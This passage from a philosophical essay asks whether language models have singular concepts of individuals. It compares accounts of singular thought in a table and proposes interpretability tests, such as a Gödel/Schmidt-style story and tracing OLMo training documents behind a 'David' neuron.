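But if reference depends on history, the name refers to one bridge in the first model and a different bridge in the second. Probes, sparse autoencoders and steering experiments could not reveal this difference.

Wheeler's "swamp" model concerns whether a feature is about anything at all, not just which thing it is about. The swamp model is an exact copy of a language model that comes into existence by accident, without designers or training text. It would have the same neuron for Obama and give the same answers, but according to Wheeler its output would not be true. If a concept has to be about something to be singular, the original could contain singular concepts while its copy contained none.

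How much this matters depends on the account. Geirsson lists three conditions that philosophers have proposed for singular thought. The first is that the thinker doesn't reach the object through a description, which everyone in the table below accepts. They differ over the other two:

| Account | Must the object exist? | Must the thinker be acquainted with it? | Could internal evidence be enough? |
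|---|---|---|---|
| Jeshion | No | No, but it must matter to the thinker | Perhaps |
| Recanati | Yes | Yes, or correctly expect to be; a chain of names will do | No |
| Most direct-reference theorists | Yes | Yes, but a chain of names will do | No |
| Geirsson | Sets the question aside | Yes, by perceiving and attending to it | No |

The last column is an inference from the others. Jeshion allows singular thoughts about Vulcan, a nonexistent planet that astronomers once named. On her view, a thought is singular mainly because of how the mind organises it, and one could hope to find that kind of organisation inside a model. Recanati denies that a thought about Vulcan is singular, but he accepts that the thinker has the vehicle for a singular thought, namely a file. The accidental copy would presumably have the vehicle too.

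So internal evidence can show whether a model has a suitable vehicle for a singular concept, and it can rule out candidates. A neuron that responds equally to Obama and Trump, and has the same effect for both, isn't a singular concept of either. The known-entity direction is ruled out for the same reason, whatever its history. Internal evidence can also show which facts about an individual a model treats as belonging together, and whether it does the same with facts about a kind.

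Researchers can also test whether a description governs the representation. Kripke imagined that a man called Schmidt had proved the theorem Kurt Gödel is famous for, and that Gödel had stolen it. On the description theory, "Gödel" would then refer to Schmidt. Researchers could give a model a similar story about a different famous person, since its training text probably includes discussions of Gödel and Schmidt. If the model's internal representation of the famous person stays with the name and only loses the achievement, the achievement doesn't govern it. If it moves to the unknown person who did the work, the representation is closer to a description. Researchers could run the same test on a structure by using a replica of the Golden Gate Bridge.

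Neither outcome would establish what the representation is about. For that, researchers would also need to examine the training data. Nobody can recover every conversation through which a person learned the name "David", but the developers of OLMo, one of the models in which Yona and colleagues looked for entity cells, have published its training text. Researchers could therefore try to measure what Evans called the dominant source. They could trace which documents contributed most to a neuron that responds to "David", and check whether those documents are about the biblical king, Michelangelo's statue or many different people with that name.
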